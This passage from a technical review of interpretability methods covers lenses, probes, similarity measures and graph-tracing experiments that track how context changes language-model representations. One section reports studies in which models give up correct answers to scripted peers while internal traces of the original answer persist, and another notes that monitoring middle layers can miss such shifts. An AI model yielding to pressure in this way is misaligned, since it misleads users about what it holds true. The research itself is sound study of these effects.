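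Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens fails, so errors from using an untrained lens can't fully explain it. But the pattern shows later layers suppressing the old answer, and it gives no early sign of the new one. Although the context was pushing the models towards the false labels, the middle layers still favoured the true ones. Someone monitoring those layers would have seen less of the change than someone reading the output.

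*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 lead a model to add one to every sum. The paper argues that models handle both this task and false labels in two steps, by working out the ordinary answer and then altering it. If so, the final answer depends on the right answer in the middle layers, and "suppression" may be the wrong word for what happens to it.

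*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper reversal in Llama-3.2-1B. The model had to classify descriptions of dogs after seeing eight examples all labelled "cat". Logit-lens accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. With balanced labels, it was also about 100% in the middle layers but fell to 49% at the output. Every test question had the answer "dog", so a lens that favoured "dog" for every description would also score 100%. Liu points out that both conditions use the same lens, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't establish that the model had worked out the right answer.

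Liu also copied activations from balanced prompts into misleading ones. Doing this at layers 9, 14 and 15 recovered 42% of the difference in outputs, and adding layers 7 and 10 raised this to 89%. The labels were therefore already affecting layers where lens accuracy was close to 100%. Lens accuracy is a threshold score, so the log-odds at each layer would be more informative.

### Readable and used

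A high lens reading is somewhat stronger evidence than high probe accuracy. As Halawi and colleagues argue, a lens succeeds only along a direction that the model later reads, which isn't true of a probe. A high lens reading still doesn't show whether the particular answer depends on the information the lens detected.

Probes and the logit lens can disagree considerably. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted one example in prompts that taught a rule. Probes detected both the true and the corrupted rule in early-to-middle layers, while the logit lens gave both rules probabilities near zero until late in the network. At the last layer, the true rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22. They conclude that models first encode the conflict and later resolve it. Part of the gap may come from the methods,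 though, since only the probes were trained, and the prompts used with the lens were reworded to ask for the rule instead of the result.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether an answer still affects a model after the model abandons it. A model first answered a question like the one about the Sagrada Família. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong capital, and the model answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain. For each lens, Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated country or city ranked among the top 100 tokens at chosen layers, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. When models had given in to their peers, the Jacobian lens scored 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens scored at most 0.06. The top-100 cutoff explains some of this difference. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the logit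 lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better on Gemma.

Adding the direction for "Spain" back into the representation made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger. Adding the direction for an unrelated place did so in 8% and 9% of cases. This had no effect in Gemma, although "Spain" was about as readable there as in the larger Qwen model. The traces also persisted when the researchers hid the model's first answer, so a model can recompute "Spain" from the question while stating the majority's view. A trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model still believes its first answer or will return to it.

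It is even harder to draw conclusions when the lens finds nothing. In an earlier version of the experiment, a coordinator told the model which letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The lens should have found the model's own letter, but ranked it first in 0 of 1,000 cases. This weakens the evidence in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), where a Jacobian lens found no sign that a model given a false statement in its prompt still treated it as false. The model may have accepted the statement, or the lens may have missed signs that the model still disbelieved it.

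The best lens for reading an answer may also be a poor guide to where the model uses it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to choose a layer for steering Gemma-2-2B. On analogies, choosing by the logit lens gave the best layer, while choosing by the tuned lens gave one three layers earlier, where steering had 8% as much effect.

### Uncertainty across layers

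An abrupt rise from one layer to the next within a column of the table is normal, and isn't evidence that the context is close to changing the answer. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. The probability of the letter the model finally chose rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it levelled off lower for wrong answers. The layer at which the model's top choice stopped changing was only weakly related to errors, with most correlations below 0.3 and nearly all positive.

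Combining many readings works better. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained a classifier on logit-lens features from all layers, such as the uncertainty of each provisional prediction and the rank of the chosen token. For six models, it predicted with 73–78% accuracy whether answers to trivia questions were right. The tuned lens did no better on the three models that had one. Intermediate layers together predicted correctness better than the final layer alone, but they supplied many more features. The most useful individual features came from the final layer.

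The same team tested how models use material in their context. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the trivia questions correctly without a supporting passage, 89% with a correct one and 36% with one in which the answer had been replaced by a wrong one. To compare passages, the team combined how closely the model's output representation resembled the parts of the passage it attended to with how far the MLP steps changed the logit lens's distribution. Averaged over four models, this internal measure ranked the correct passage above the incorrect one in 79% of cases, against 85% for the log-probability of the right answer. When the alternative was an irrelevant passage, the internal measure did better, at 84% against 77% for the log-probability. It also doesn't require the right answer. However, the experiment did not track either measure as the context grew.

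### Lens readings over many context lengths

Testing whether intermediate layers change before the output does requires lens readings and output log-probabilities at the same series of context lengths. Halawi and colleagues measured outputs with 0 to 40 examples, but they compared lens curves by type of label. In the cat-and-dog task, Liu measured outputs with four to eight "cat" labels out of eight, but ran the lens only on the balanced and all-"cat" prompts.

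*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) measured the activity of attention heads that it links to the task at different shot counts. With more shots, more of these heads became active and their outputs grew stronger. In 14 of 17 tasks, the number or strength of these heads correlated positively with accuracy. But the correlation doesn't show whether the heads changed before accuracy did, because two measures that both rise with the number of shots will correlate regardless of which rises first.

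Ni and Zou's debates contain a possible early sign. When the smaller Qwen model resisted its peers, the unstated country or city behind the peers' wrong answer scored 0.16, against 0.02 when a peer only mentioned that answer in passing. The model's internal state may have moved towards the peers' view without changing its answer. The other two models with clear readings showed almost no such effect, and Ni and Zou did not test whether a high score predicted giving in later. When they followed the smaller Qwen model over further rounds, the trace of its original premise fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third, but this decline came after the model had given in.

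None of these studies shows an intermediate layer shifting at a shorter context length than the output's log-probability.

### Long answers and unfamiliar text

A lens gives a distribution over one token, which may not be enough to identify a longer answer. In one experiment, Liu used the labels "very positive" and "very negative". The examples raised the output probability of "very" from below 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98, whichever label they favoured. A layer-by-context table for that first token would show the model learning the format, not its verdict. The researcher should add "very" to the prompt and read the lens at that position, where the choice between "positive" and "negative" is still open. The researcher could also add up lens log-probabilities over several positions, but the total would no longer describe a single representation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that the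 exact link between lens log-odds and one direction holds only for single-token labels.

A tuned lens can also become less accurate on text unlike its training data. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on 2,048-token chunks of ordinary text. A prompt with 64 near-identical examples looks quite different, and a long conversation may be longer than any training chunk. The lens also applies the same correction at every position in a layer, but Lubana and colleagues found that representations later in a text take more dimensions to describe. A trend along a row of the table may therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

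Evidence is mixed on how well a lens fitted to a base model works on its chat version. A tuned lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked as well on conversations with its chat version, Vicuna, as one trained on Vicuna itself. In Ni and Zou's study, a Jacobian lens fitted to the base version of Gemma scored 0.11 on the chat version, while one fitted to the chat version scored 0.24.

Predictions read from intermediate layers can be more accurate than the model's output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process driven by states that the observer can't see. The tuned lens's predictions at intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final predictions, even though the lens had only learned to match those final predictions. Later layers may have discarded useful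 information, or the lens's correction may have happened to suit these sequences.

Researchers can check for lens drift by measuring the KL divergence between the lens and the output at every context length, using control questions that the context shouldn't affect. If the divergence at layer 20 stays the same for these questions from 1 to 64 shots while the target's row changes shape, lens drift is a less likely explanation for that change. Researchers can also refit the lens on prompts in the experiment's format. The refitted lens may learn which answers usually follow such prompts, so they need to test it on tasks not used to fit it.

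## How can representations at different context lengths be compared?

Probes and lenses can detect changes only in properties the researcher has chosen to measure, such as factuality or the probability of an answer. A researcher can compare a model's representations directly to find out whether a context has changed them at all.

### The same items after different contexts

The researcher appends a fixed set of test items, such as 200 short questions, to contexts of several lengths. For each item, the researcher records the model's representation at one layer and one token, usually the last token. The vectors from each context length form a table with one row per item.

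Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, did this with the words of a chapter from a Harry Potter novel, varying how many earlier sentences each model received. In two recurrent networks, an older design, sentences beyond the third had hardly any effect on the first layer. In BERT, an early transformer, each extra sentence changed the representations by roughly the same amount.

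Comparing every length with the shortest shows how far the representations have moved in total. Comparing every length with the longest shows when they came close to their final form. But that form depends on the longest context the researcher tested, and a representation that drifts steadily will approach its endpoint wherever the endpoint is. Comparing neighbouring lengths shows where change is fastest, if the gaps between lengths are equal or the researcher adjusts for their size.

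High similarity between representations at neighbouring context lengths doesn't prove that the representation has settled. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-2-7B, the cosine similarity between neighbouring "function vectors", which summarise a task using the outputs of selected attention heads, approached 1 as the number of examples rose from 4 to 10. But if attention spreads evenly over N examples, adding one changes the result by only about 1/(N + 1), so neighbouring vectors would become more alike even if the total change kept growing.

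### Three measures of similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length, or norm, of u. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The researcher calculates it for each item at two context lengths and averages over the items.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the layout of the items. At each context length, the researcher measures the distance dᵢⱼ between every pair of items i and j, then correlates the two lists of distances:

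RSA(L, M) = corr[dᵢⱼ(L), dᵢⱼ(M)], over all pairs i < j

where L and M are context lengths. Abnar and colleagues used the cosine between items instead of a distance, but the principle is the same.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares layouts. Let X and Y be the tables of vectors at the two lengths, after subtracting each column's average. In the form given by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*,

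CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An equivalent calculation is to take the dot product of every pair of items at each length, write each set of dot products as one long vector, and find the cosine between the two vectors. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the items together, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

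### Three items that rotate together

Suppose a model represents three foods with two numbers each: tomato as (4, 0), apple as (4, 3) and carrot as (0, 3). As the context grows, all three vectors rotate by the same angle.

| Shots | Rotation | Cosine to 0 shots | Cosine to previous row | Cosine to 64 shots | Distances: tomato–apple, apple–carrot, tomato–carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 3, 4, 5 |
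| 4 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 16 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 64 | 90° | 0.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 3, 4, 5 |

Cosine similarity to the start falls to zero, although each row is fairly similar to the one before. The distances never change, so RSA and CKA equal 1 throughout.

Now suppose that a conversation moves only the tomato, from (4, 0) to (0, 6). Its distance from the apple grows from 3 to 5, and its distance from the carrot shrinks from 5 to 3. RSA drops from 1 to −1 because the order of the distances has reversed, while CKA drops only to 0.53. The average cosine is 0.67, a smaller change than the 60° rotation produced, even though this scenario looks more like a model that has begun to treat tomatoes as vegetables.

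A common rotation can still matter, because later layers have fixed weights and may process a rotated vector quite differently even if the layout is intact. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in real models. Each query contained a random walk over a grid whose nodes were named after fruits, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. The query followed 0 to 32 solved demonstrations, each on a grid with the fruits in different places.

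Accuracy rose with demonstrations in all three Qwen3 models tested, on all five kinds of grid. The layout of the query's nodes hardly changed, and probes trained separately at each shot count identified adjacent nodes about equally well. However, the node representations shifted together in a direction nearly perpendicular to the subspace that encoded the map of the grid. That subspace also moved, so probes trained on representations recorded with demonstrations failed on those recorded without them.

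The researchers then erased the map from the representations. Relative to erasing a random subspace of the same size, this damaged the model's predictions more with demonstrations than without them. The demonstrations apparently helped the model use a map it already had, though Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that other effects, such as ruling out candidate answers, also contributed. RSA and CKA would presumably have shown little of the shift that accompanied the improvement.

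### Position and length

Adding context moves the test item to a later token position, and representations carry information about position. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each representation into four parts:

h = overall mean + position part + context part + remainder

The position part of a representation is the average representation at that position over many texts, minus the overall mean. On the same collection of web text, its size relative to the centred representations was 0.84 in GPT-2 but 0.14 in Llama 2. Position could therefore account for most of a fall in cosine similarity in one model but not in another.

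Models without any explicit position signal have the same problem. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, found that by the seventh layer of such a model, each position had a distinct average vector. A researcher can estimate these averages from unrelated texts and subtract them. If every item is at the same position, the position part is the same for all of them, so it cancels in CKA and in RSA with ordinary distances, but not in RSA based on cosines.

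Dong and colleagues also found that the position vectors in several models changed rapidly beyond 2,048 tokens, the length of the longest texts used in that stage of training. A sudden drop in similarity near a model's training length may therefore be unrelated to what the context contains.

Subtracting an average removes only the typical effect of position. A more direct control is to put the same items after irrelevant or shuffled text of equal length. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, recorded the same final tokens after an original passage and after a shuffled version of it. Shuffling keeps the words, the length and the position but destroys the order. They then corrected the cosine for the similarity of unrelated tokens:

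corrected similarity = average cos(h, h′) − A

where h and h′ are the representations of one token after the two versions, and A is the average cosine between different tokens. A cosine of 0.95 indicates strong similarity if A is 0.3, but not if A is 0.99.

Shuffled text isn't neutral either. Sun and Hsieh found that A rose as shuffling made the text less regular, so the researcher needs to measure A separately for each type and length of context. Shuffling a list of worked examples also destroys its format, so examples in the same format but with irrelevant content would make a closer comparison.

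### Norms and dominant dimensions

A context can also change the norms of the vectors. This doesn't affect cosine similarity, but ordinary distances grow if the vectors get longer. RSA and CKA are unaffected only if the vectors for all the items grow by the same factor. To see how much this matters, one can plot the average norm at each context length and repeat the analysis with every vector rescaled to norm 1. Comparing raw distances across layers is even riskier, since Song and Zhong found that the average norm in GPT-2 grew more than a hundredfold from the first layers to the last.

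A few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers in a vector is 100 at both context lengths, and the others are about 1 in size and unrelated between the two lengths. The cosine is about 10,000 / 14,095, or 0.71. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four transformers, including GPT-2 and BERT. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens.

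These dimensions were strongly correlated with token position. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. They correct for this by standardising each dimension, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a sweep over context lengths, the researcher should calculate these means and standard deviations once, from all lengths together. Standardising each length separately would remove any shift common to all the items, including a meaningful one like the shift in the fruit grids.

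### Too few items, or too many occurrences

CKA is badly inflated when there are few items and many dimensions. For two unrelated random tables with N items and P dimensions each, an approximation cited by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For random representations with 4,096 dimensions, the chance level of CKA is 0.99 with 50 items and 0.80 with 1,000. Real representations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so their chance level is usually lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the chance level rises with the number of dimensions that a set of representations effectively uses. A growing context can change that number, so a curve of CKA against context length might bend only because the chance level changed.

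Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which gives about zero for unrelated data, together with a shuffled control. The control recalculates the score after pairing each item at one length with a random item at the other. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeat this shuffling many times, set a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes zero. If the researcher searches many layers and reports the highest score, every shuffle must include the same search, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

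They also measure the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that stay the same, which is much less sensitive to the number of dimensions. By chance this share is k/(n − 1) for n items, or about 0.10 for five neighbours among 50 items. In a context sweep, though, beating chance is easy, because the items contain the same words at every length and so will nearly always resemble themselves more than they resemble each other. The comparison with irrelevant context is more informative.

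Averaging causes a different problem. Some researchers represent a word by the average of its vectors over all its occurrences in a context, and a longer context has more occurrences. Suppose each vector is the sum of a stable part and independent noise of equal size. Two such averages then have a cosine of about 0.5 if each uses one occurrence, 0.8 with four and 0.94 with 16. The representation would seem to stabilise as the context grew, although only the noise had shrunk. Averaging the same number of occurrences at every length avoids this. Matsutani and colleagues averaged over all the occurrences in the query, which was the same at every shot count.

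### Straightening in Gemma 2

A different approach is to calculate one geometric property at each context length and follow its value. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* did this with the path that representations take from token to token in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. If xₖ is the representation of token k at one layer, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ. The curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps:

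cₖ = arccos[vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖)]

An angle of zero means the path continues straight. Unrelated points in a space of many dimensions give angles of about 120°, because each step tends to undo part of the one before. The researchers averaged the angles over a sequence and defined straightening as the average at the first layer minus the average at a later layer. They reasoned that a straight path is easier to extrapolate, which might help the model predict the next token. In 600 passages of ordinary prose, the path straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and much less when the tokens were shuffled.

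The main experiment used random walks on a 6 × 6 grid, adapted from the graph-tracing study by Park and colleagues. Each of the 36 nodes was named with a common word, and the model read only the sequence of words. The researchers then measured how it processed a new five-word walk on the same grid. Neither this walk nor any four-word stretch of it had appeared before. After a long context, the model gave neighbouring nodes higher logits than other nodes, and the path through the test walk was about 0.75 standard deviations straighter than after a short context.

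Copying doesn't seem to explain the result, since the straightening was almost the same when the test walk had already appeared once, early in the context. The researchers also built a grid with 16 hidden nodes, each of which produced one of four related words at random. The path straightened even when the test walk contained pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the context, so the effect extends to links the model had to infer.

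Straightening and the logit gap between neighbours and other nodes both grew across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The correlation between their averages was 0.87, and it was 0.99 when the neighbours' logits alone were used instead of the gap.

These figures are less decisive than they seem. Even the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98. If we treat the five averages as independent, a 95% interval for the 0.87 runs from about −0.05 to 0.99. The 0.99 describes the five averages much more reliably, but a shared trend could still produce it.

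Measurements at five context lengths also provide very little evidence about whether straightening rises before the logits change. They could show that it does if straightening rose across one whole gap between lengths while the logits stayed flat, but both measures grew with context. The four gaps cover 960 tokens, so at least one spans 240 or more, and within it straightening could rise before, after or at the same time as the logits.

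Position could also affect the comparison, because the test walk came near the start of the text in the short condition and near the end in the long one. The researchers used shuffled text as a control for prose but had no similar control for the grids. Putting an equally long random sequence of the same 36 words before the same test walk would separate the effect of learning the grid from the effect of position.

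### Where straightening and learning come apart

The researchers found no such link in few-shot tasks. They gave the model eight question-and-answer examples followed by a test question, and measured straightness separately for the question, the formatting before the answer, and the answer. When the task was to name a country's capital, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the question became about 2.2 standard deviations less straight after the first example, then stayed roughly level. The path through the answer did not change significantly.

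Riddles with multiple-choice answers gave a similar result. With eight solved riddles in the context, the path through the list of choices was straighter than with none, but the path through the answer was less straight. So straightening may reflect how predictable the next piece of text is, for example because a template repeats, rather than whether the model has worked out the task. Someone who averaged straightness over whole examples could easily mistake growing familiarity with the format for learning the task.

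The Gemma study did not intervene on the representations, but King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) did in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, using two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. They nudged the representation of one token and measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the model is less certain. Nudges within the plane of the two most recent steps changed entropy in line with curvature. Nudges in random directions showed no reliable relationship between the two, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change in curvature. Increasing curvature alone therefore isn't enough to make the model less certain.

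Without intervention, curvature predicted the entropy after individual tokens with a correlation of only about 0.15, explaining roughly 2% of the variation. The measurements differ from those in Gemma, but the contrast with 0.99 illustrates how a relationship between averages can be far stronger than the relationship in any single text.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
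|---|---|---|
| Has each item's representation changed direction? | Cosine to the shortest context, with an equal-length control | Changes in norm, and whether the items moved together or separately |
| Have the items moved relative to each other? | RSA | A rotation or shift common to all items |
| Has the overall layout changed? | Debiased CKA | A common rotation or shift, and changes along minor dimensions |
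| Does each item still have the same nearest neighbours? | Share of neighbours kept | Changes in distance that leave the neighbours the same |
| Has the path through a text become straighter? | Straightening | Which answer the path leads to |

Cosine and RSA are more informative together than either is alone. If cosine falls while RSA stays near 1, the items have probably moved together, whereas if both fall, their layout has changed too.

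None of these scores can identify what changed. A fall in cosine might come from a change in topic, format, speaker or answer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by one simple property and one complex property. The network learned both perfectly, but the simple property accounted for over half the variation in its representations and the complex one for about 5%. By RSA, this network was very similar to networks trained on the simple property alone and very different from those trained on the complex one. A context that changed how a language model handled a complex property might likewise barely affect the score.

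A high score doesn't rule out a changed answer either. Suppose the final vector has length 100 and the "yes" and "no" rows of the output matrix differ by a vector of length 1. Moving the final vector 2 units along that difference could lower the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.27 and reverse the greedy answer. If the movement is perpendicular to the original vector, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 0.9998. To detect such a change, the researcher has to measure movement along a direction with a known meaning, such as a probe's direction or the difference between two output rows.

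## Does internal reorganisation come before correct answers in the graph-tracing experiment?

A researcher can also make a change in layout interpretable by building the context around a hidden structure and measuring whether the representations come to match it. Park and colleagues did this in the graph-tracing experiment. Their result is the most direct evidence so far that a model's representations change before its predictions do, but other researchers have disputed what it means.

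### The task and its score

Park and colleagues placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated the context by walking randomly between horizontal and vertical neighbours and listing the words visited in order. Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence and had to predict the next word. Other versions used a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal lattice of 30. For the ring, the context listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk.

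The paper's "accuracy" is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words:

accuracy = Σ p(w | context), over all neighbours w of the current word

If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the score is their sum, 0.5, whichever word is the greedy answer. Because the score is continuous, a late rise can't come from marking each answer as right or wrong.

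Some of the early rise may come from the model learning which words occur rather than how they are linked, much as a first example can teach a model the format of an answer. A model that had learned only the words, and gave each of the 16 the same probability, would score 0.19, because a word on this grid has three neighbours on average.

### Dirichlet energy

For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's representations at one layer over the word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then calculated the Dirichlet energy of these averages:

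E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. The sum counts every link twice, once in each order.

Suppose three words form a path, apple–bird–milk, and a model represents each word with a single number. If the numbers are 0, 2 and 4, each link contributes the squared difference, 2² = 4, and counting each link twice gives an energy of 16. Halving all three numbers reduces the energy to 4, although the words are still evenly spaced in the same order.

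| Apple, bird, milk | Arrangement | Energy | Standardised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | right order | 16 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2 | right order, half the size | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 1 | wrong order, half the size | 10 | 15 |
| 0, 0, 0 | all in one place | 0 | undefined |

The raw energy is even lower for the small wrong arrangement than for the large right one. Standardising the representations before calculating the energy removes this problem and rules out the trivial solution in the last row, where the model gives every word the same vector. With standardised representations, Park and colleagues got similar but noisier curves, especially for rings.

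Until the context fills the 50-token window, averaging over more and more occurrences can also lower the raw energy, just as it can inflate cosine similarity.

Energy can also miss a new structure that occupies only a few dimensions. In one experiment, Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled order on a ring. They examined the representations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After a long context, the ordinary order of the week still dominated the first two directions, while the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy fell. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first but eventually followed the shuffled order.

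### The order of the two changes

On the 4 × 4 grid, the energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly. Park and colleagues found the same order on rings and hexagonal lattices, and in four other Llama and Gemma models. They conclude that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions.

This comparison is stricter than most claims of an early internal change, because the output measure is a probability. It also compares the end of the energy's fall with the start of the accuracy's steep rise, which should make a lead harder to find. But accuracy was already rising slowly while the energy fell, so the order might differ if we compared the first reliable movement in each curve. Noise can also easily shift the energy's minimum, because the curve levels off after falling. Applying the same rule to both curves,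 such as the context length at which each completes half of its total change, would make any lead more trustworthy.

The energy does not always fall. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues repeated the task with a ring of 16 words and a normalised energy, the energy went from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. By then the ring was clearly visible in a PCA plot. Evidently, a ring can appear in a two-dimensional plot without a fall in the energy calculated over all 4,096 dimensions.

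### A slow phase and a fast phase

The accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply when plotted against the logarithm of context length. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the rise and took the point where the lines met as the transition. The context length at the transition increased with the size of the grid, following a power law in the grid's width.

Such a break is a change of slope, not a jump in accuracy. It may not be a real change of slope either, because a smooth curve can look broken on a logarithmic axis. Consider a model whose accuracy after N tokens is N/(N + 200). It gains 0.04 between 1 and 10 tokens, 0.29 between 10 and 100, and 0.50 between 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, two straight lines meeting somewhere in the middle would fit this curve fairly well, but the gain per token is largest at the start and declines from there.

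The power law is also consistent with gradual learning. If the model needs a certain number of visits to each word, the 200 in the formula grows in proportion to the number of words. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape, so the position of any fitted break grows in proportion to the square of the grid's width.

Park and colleagues compared the accuracy with two copying baselines. The simpler one assumes perfect performance on any word that has appeared in the context once, and none on other words. For n words and a context of l tokens, if every word is equally likely at every step, the expected accuracy is

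1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

The other baseline requires two appearances. On a grid of 25 words, the one-appearance baseline reaches 0.64 after 25 tokens and 0.98 after 100, while the two-appearance baseline reaches 0.26 and 0.91. Neither matched the model's curve, and Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does something more interesting than copying. But both baselines assume copying is perfect after one or two examples. A copying mechanism that strengthens with each repetition would improve more slowly and could produce quite different curves.

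### Percolation

Park and colleagues suggest bond percolation, a process studied in physics, as a possible explanation of the break. The process starts with unconnected points and adds links between them at random. At first the links form small clusters, but beyond a critical number of links, a single large cluster forms and connects much of the graph.

Mathematically, while a graph is in separate pieces, an arrangement that gives every word in a piece the same vector has zero energy. This arrangement shows which piece a word belongs to but not the layout within that piece. A low-energy arrangement that keeps the words apart has to reveal the grid only once most of the graph is connected. So if the model registers links gradually, the grid should appear at about the point where the registered links connect most of the graph.

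Park and colleagues call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small enough to blur any sharp transition, and they say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of 100. They don't discuss another difficulty, which is that the links a random walk has crossed always form a single connected piece, so nothing in the grid contexts resembles separate clusters joining up. The hypothesis could still hold if the model fails to register many links the first time they appear. The random pairs used for the ring are a closer match to percolation.

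### Induction circuits

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation of both the accuracy and the geometry. An induction circuit, a mechanism Olsson and colleagues studied in detail, continues repeated sequences. It needs two kinds of attention head.

Suppose the walk has contained "apple bird" and now reaches "apple" again. When "bird" first appeared, a previous-token head copied information about "apple" into the representation of "bird", which marked it as a word that had followed "apple". At the second "apple", an induction head attends to the marked "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. If "house" has also followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability between the two.

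Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so every word copied in this way is a valid answer, and the model doesn't need a map of the grid to produce it. The argument is weaker for the ring, where the end of one random pair and the start of the next usually aren't neighbours. Arditi tested only the 4 × 4 grid.

To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B random sequences that repeated after 32 tokens, then ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the previous token or to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Setting the output of the top-ranked heads to zero had these approximate effects on the graph-tracing task:

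| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long context | Grid visible in PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | yes |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | no |
| 32 other heads at random | 0.85 | – |

Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but kept rising with context, whereas it stopped rising without the previous-token heads. Induction heads also matter beyond puzzles of this kind. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* that removing induction heads harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens, particularly in models that copy or repeat layers to gain depth.

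Removing 32 induction heads left the grid intact, which shows that the geometry isn't enough for high accuracy. The geometry may still contribute, because the one intervention that destroyed the grid, removing previous-token heads, also produced the lowest accuracy. But previous-token heads also feed the induction heads, so this intervention can't separate the effect of losing the grid from the effect of disrupting the induction heads.

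### How neighbour mixing draws a grid

A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the representation of the current one. In a random walk that word is a neighbour, and over many occurrences each neighbour takes its turn. The average representation of a word therefore contains something of all its neighbours. Arditi calls this neighbour mixing and models it as

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

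where eᵢ is the word's original vector. In a simulation with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, PCA showed no structure before mixing and a clear 4 × 4 grid after a single round.

The path apple–bird–milk shows why this works. Let a, b and m be the original vectors, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another, so that every pair of words is equally far apart. After one round of mixing, they become

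apple: a + b
bird: b + (a + m)/2
milk: m + b

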